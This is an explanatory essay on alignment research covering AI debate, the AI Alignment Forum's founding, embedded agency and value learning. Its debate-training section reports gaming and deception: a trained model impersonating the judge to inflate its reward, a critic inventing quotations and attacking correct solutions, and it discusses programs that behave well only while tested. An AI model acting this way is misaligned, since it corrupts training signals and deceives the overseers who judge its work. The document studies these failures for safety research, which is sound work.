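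If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side. As in Ought's experiment with film reviews, small doubts about each step add up over a long argument.

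Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE had been too optimistic. If the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA, roughly those the judge can verify from a complete written argument with some random checks. Much expert knowledge may not qualify, because it relies on experience that is hard to turn into steps a layperson can follow. They thought the problem might also limit amplification.

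### Probabilities instead of objections

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its debates, an honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. But the version of an argument that a human can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to explore only part of it, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the natural ways of doing this bring back the problem of hidden flaws.

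In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob no longer has to point to the false claim. Alice, the prover, splits the problem into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. For RSA-2048, he might give each half of the dishonest argument 50 per cent, without knowing which half is false. His probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them apart from the truth with a practical amount of computation. If Alice has hidden the flaw from herself as well as from Bob, she can't show that his estimates are wrong.

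This removes the unfair demand on the honest side, at least in a mathematical model. Bob's estimates must still be precise, because a small error can change the verdict on an argument that depends on dozens of steps being correct, as some of the honest physics arguments did.

### Human judges and AI judges

Many early language tests of debate gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate could then help just by showing the judge the relevant passages, and its advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Two studies from 2026 tested debate without hidden texts.

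In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined a worry from the 2018 paper that people may keep believing what they believed before. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and chose again.

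Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance, so having an opponent seems to matter. But guessing would be right half the time, and a training signal with 57.6 per cent accuracy would reward the wrong answer about four times in ten. Groups of judges did better, with weighted voting raising their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

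Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent. That fall could have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offered an explanation for such differences. In its tests on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with a critic than when the proposer defended its solution unopposed. The critic made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. Where it didn't help, judges tended to summarise the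 objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which extra moves let a weak judge settle harder problems. The result may only mean that these judges could check a good objection as soon as they saw it.

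### Training with debate

Both studies used debaters that had not been trained to win. The 2018 proposal was to use debate as a training method, which gives a model many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with Rohin Shah as the last author. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

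The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model, playing Alice, wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour, so six votes gave her a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the vote and received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

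Without Bob, Alice's reward rose but her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did so about 90 per cent of the time. With Bob, she didn't develop these tricks, and her accuracy stayed near its peak, which was also slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

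The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

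Bob's behaviour also gives reason to doubt that truth has a natural advantage. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply helped the weakened judge, so a second round can be useful after all. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and he improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained to do that directly.

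Mathematics is also a favourable setting because a judge can sometimes work out the answer independently. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to detect on questions about values or open-ended research, and want to test debate on those next.

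## The Alignment Forum's launch, embedded agency and value learning

In 2018 researchers working on amplification, debate and other approaches published on company blogs, personal sites and LessWrong, and had no shared place to discuss each other's work. The closest was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI (2015) opened on 18 March 2015 for technical discussion of its own research problems. Many early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory, according to the forum post *Welcome, new contributors!*. On the separate site, visiting academics no longer found decision theory next to posts about polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. But the forum covered only one approach to alignment, and its design made it hard to bring in new people.

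LessWrong's developers built the AI Alignment Forum to replace MIRI's forum. Raymond Arnold announced a closed trial on 10 July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (2018). Oliver Habryka, the lead developer, announced the full launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The team copied over everything from the old site and planned to close it within weeks.

Only members could post and comment on the new Forum, but every post and comment also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply. Members could promote good LessWrong posts to the Forum, and a writer whose work they promoted often became a candidate for membership. Each site kept its own reputation scores. During the trial, one LessWrong user complained that this added another layer of status to the site.

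The developers' first aim was to avert catastrophes from unaligned AI by helping researchers at different organisations talk to each other and making it easier for newcomers to start. They thought they might have founded a journal or a conference two decades earlier, but a forum allowed much faster review. They asked 34 people from the trial how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 out of 5 and machine learning research 4.2, while forecasts about general AI scored 2.2.

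The Forum opened with three sequences, to be released at about one post a day. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote the sequence on embedded agency, Christiano wrote one on iterated amplification, and Shah wrote and compiled one on value learning. Shah reported the launch as a highlight in issue #31 of the newsletter, on 5 November. He expected to want to highlight every post, so he gave each sequence its own category and asked readers to treat everything in it as highlighted.

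The Forum still works in much the same way. Its FAQ, which includes the section *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, dates from 2021 and was still on the site in September 2026. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, but only 50 to 100 people were full members. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, though since August 2021 anyone can submit a post for review. The LessWrong team runs the site, and an independent board oversees major decisions. The field may also get a journal, which the founders decided against in 2018. *An Alignment Journal* announces a journal with philanthropic funding and lists Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate, among its advisers.

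### Agents inside their own world

Demski and Garrabrant argued that the standard formal models of a rational agent place it outside the world it acts on, and that this hides basic problems. They later rewrote their posts as a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can change his brain. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is too small to hold an accurate model of that world, which may contain copies of her. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her.

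Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so one ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest.

AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, but no computer can run AIXI itself. Its list of possible environments therefore excludes any world containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the theory behind such agents assumes the true environment is on the list, so its results don't apply in that case.

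Demski and Garrabrant sorted Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping clusters. Decision theory is about how she can choose the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models are models small enough to fit inside her. They all leave something out, so the evidence may eventually count against every one of them. Shah noted that a Bayesian would then go with the hypothesis it had "disproven the least", which probably wouldn't work well.

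Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor that keeps its maker's goals. The successor has to learn those goals from someone who is, from its point of view, "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology" (an ontology is a way of dividing up the world). People building advanced AI would be in the maker's position, which is why Demski and Garrabrant list value learning under robust delegation.

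Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. Suppose developers search through a huge number of programs for one that makes good pizza. They might find one whose goal is to knead dough, which helps in every test but isn't the same as making good pizza. A more capable program might detect that it was being tested and behave well only until the tests ended.

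A simple case shows the limits of testing. A safe program prints 1 forever, while a dangerous one prints 1 for a while and then prints 0. Among the dangerous programs of a given length, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster with length than any function a computer can calculate. In the worst case, nobody could watch a long program for enough time to be sure it was safe, so they would have to understand how it works.

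### Proving your way to $5

The best-known puzzle in the sequence is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, under which it keeps whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

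Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though this design looks sensible. Let the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0" be P.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is also true.
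4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. So the agent proves P and takes the $5.

The agent reasons correctly throughout. Its statement about the $10 is true only because it never takes the $10, and more thinking won't correct the error.

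Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. To estimate the payoff of an action, the agent divides by the probability of taking that action. If it is certain not to take the $10, it divides zero by zero. Adding a little uncertainty avoids this but can give silly answers. An agent that believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits might always turn left, because it associates turning right with being broken.

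The agent could also try each action at random occasionally, but the decision theory post on MIRI's site describes a case where this would mislead it. An agent applies to be a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might be profitable because the employer can't predict it. But if the agent planned to steal routinely, the employer would see this in the code and not offer it the job.

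People take the $10 without any trouble. Demski and Garrabrant accepted that there may be no "correct" counterfactuals, or facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But they thought the main puzzle remained, because people and other intelligent agents do something when they weigh their options, and nobody can say exactly what it is.

Shah was also doubtful about correct counterfactuals, though he warned that he was rambling and hadn't thought about the topic much. He suspected that people build rough causal models of parts of the world, and that they disagree about what would have happened because their models differ. For example, people disagree about what would happen if a country legalised drugs partly because some assume that public opinion would have changed first. This explanation works for the two bills, but Shah saw that it would have trouble with Newcomb-like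 problems, in which something in the world has already predicted the agent's choice or is a copy of the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant took the puzzle as evidence that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency. They didn't expect real AI systems to start choosing the smaller bill, and they compared their work to science rather than engineering. This is a fair answer to the objection that no real system reasons this way. It also makes the research hard to evaluate, because they don't predict a particular failure to look for.

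### What behaviour reveals about values

Shah's sequence, which began the same week, took a more direct approach. If people can't write down what they want from an AI system, perhaps it can learn this by watching them. *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defined the term as learning a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) from human behaviour, for an AI system to maximise. The system is meant to do better than people could by themselves, so copying them isn't enough.

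To find out whether this was possible even in principle, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could then put a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of the life that led there, and see what the person did. Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values. Shah replied that if so, any plan to find a person's true utility function was doomed. He told another reader that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong thing to aim for.

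In the next post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagined a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and asked how to work out from it what the person wants. He thought this problem was wide open. More data normally improves a model's predictions, but a perfect prediction of a city planner would include all the planner's mistakes. To design a better city, an AI system would need to know which decisions were mistakes, which the table doesn't show.

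Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had turned this difficulty into a mathematical result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and Armstrong's post on it came next in the sequence. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes any biases. The planner applied to the reward function gives the person's behaviour, or policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it.

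Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains. She has two possible actions, and at least three pairs fit what she does:

| Pair | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | How she chooses | What an AI maximising her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (p, R) | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Hand her the umbrella |
| Doubly negated (−p, −R) | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Hide the umbrella |
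| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes it whatever the rewards are | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

In the doubly negated pair, she wants to get wet but always does the opposite of what she wants, so the two minus signs cancel. Watching her for longer can't show which pair is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

In another pair, she is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does. If she sometimes forgets the umbrella and gets soaked, then under this pair she wanted to get soaked that day, and an AI system that accepted the pair would help her forget the umbrella.

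Researchers often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This barely helps, because the doubly negated pair is about as simple as the reasonable one. Switching "higher" to "lower" and reversing the signs of the rewards hardly changes the length of the program.

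The zero-reward pair may even be simpler. Suppose it takes 1,000 pages to describe everything a person would do, and another 50 to explain which of those actions are mistakes. The reasonable pair needs all 1,050 pages, while the zero-reward pair needs only the first 1,000 and a line saying that the person wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such pairs are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argued, but didn't prove, that the reasonable pair is longer, partly because human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

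They concluded that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation cannot supply these. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

### How many assumptions are enough?

A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thought a few obvious assumptions would suffice to rule out the wrong values. The reader had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than for self-harm, which seemed enough to reject the doubly negated reward. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out. But many others are simpler than the right one, and he thought excluding them all would amount to writing out the right answer by hand. The reader wasn't convinced, and Armstrong asked them to spell out the simple assumptions.

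Another reply pointed out that an obvious assumption can be wrong, such as the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people are making a terrible future more likely without realising it, a system that assumes this might decide that they want that future.

Armstrong didn't think his result made value learning hopeless, and went on to look for assumptions that would make it work. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described his work on how an AI system should extend a learned concept to unfamiliar cases. This is a narrower problem, but value learning would need a solution to it, since a powerful AI system could create situations that nobody's past behaviour covers.

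The second part of Shah's *Value Learning* sequence questioned the need for a utility function at all. A common argument was that any sufficiently intelligent system must act as if it maximises some utility function, so safety depends on choosing a good one. Shah answered that even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that gives a high score to exactly those twitches. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that an advanced AI system must pursue long-term goals.

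Shah still expected people to build AI systems that pursue goals, and thought the usual dangers would apply to them. But if building such systems is a choice, people can look for an equally useful alternative. He preferred this direction in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Wei Dai asked whether Shah was more optimistic about systems that don't pursue goals or equally pessimistic about both kinds, since either view would justify studying them. A design without long-term goals doesn't need a perfect utility function, but someone still has to show that it can compete with systems that have such goals.

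Alex Turner later criticised a similar plan, which was to capture what people want very precisely in a training objective and then get the AI system to care only about that objective. In an essay described in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argued that every step included an avoidable difficulty or assumption.

### The sequences and language models

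Language models give some reason to think these problems matter less than they seemed to in 2018. Developers train these models on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and the mistakes they make, so the models don't have to learn values only from a record of someone's actions. A current model can easily infer that a woman with an umbrella wants to stay dry. It has picked up many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said behaviour alone couldn't provide. It also doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs about itself, so the five-and-ten problem seems remote.

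Christiano's essay already contains one answer. He expected ordinary progress to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, and asked what else people would need to control AI. A language model can identify mistakes that people already know how to recognise, but this doesn't enable it to identify wrong expert judgements when no person can, which is where a more capable system would be most useful.

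A model can also understand what people want without acting on it. Kenton and colleagues' model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but still attacked them when this earned more reward. The problem would be worse if developers relied less on human writing and more on reward functions that programmers write.

For embedded agency, the answer depends on the cluster. Language models don't search for proofs, but that is a weak objection to the five-and-ten problem, which was never a prediction about real systems. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about programs that behave well only during tests has become more practical now that models can notice when someone is testing them. But researchers can study this behavior in real models without first solving the five-and-ten problem, which weakens the case for starting with the theory.

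The sequences have also become dated as introductions. One reader who came to the field in late 2021 started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the Forum's reading list. The reader found it confusing but later came to appreciate it. Another reader commented that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model.
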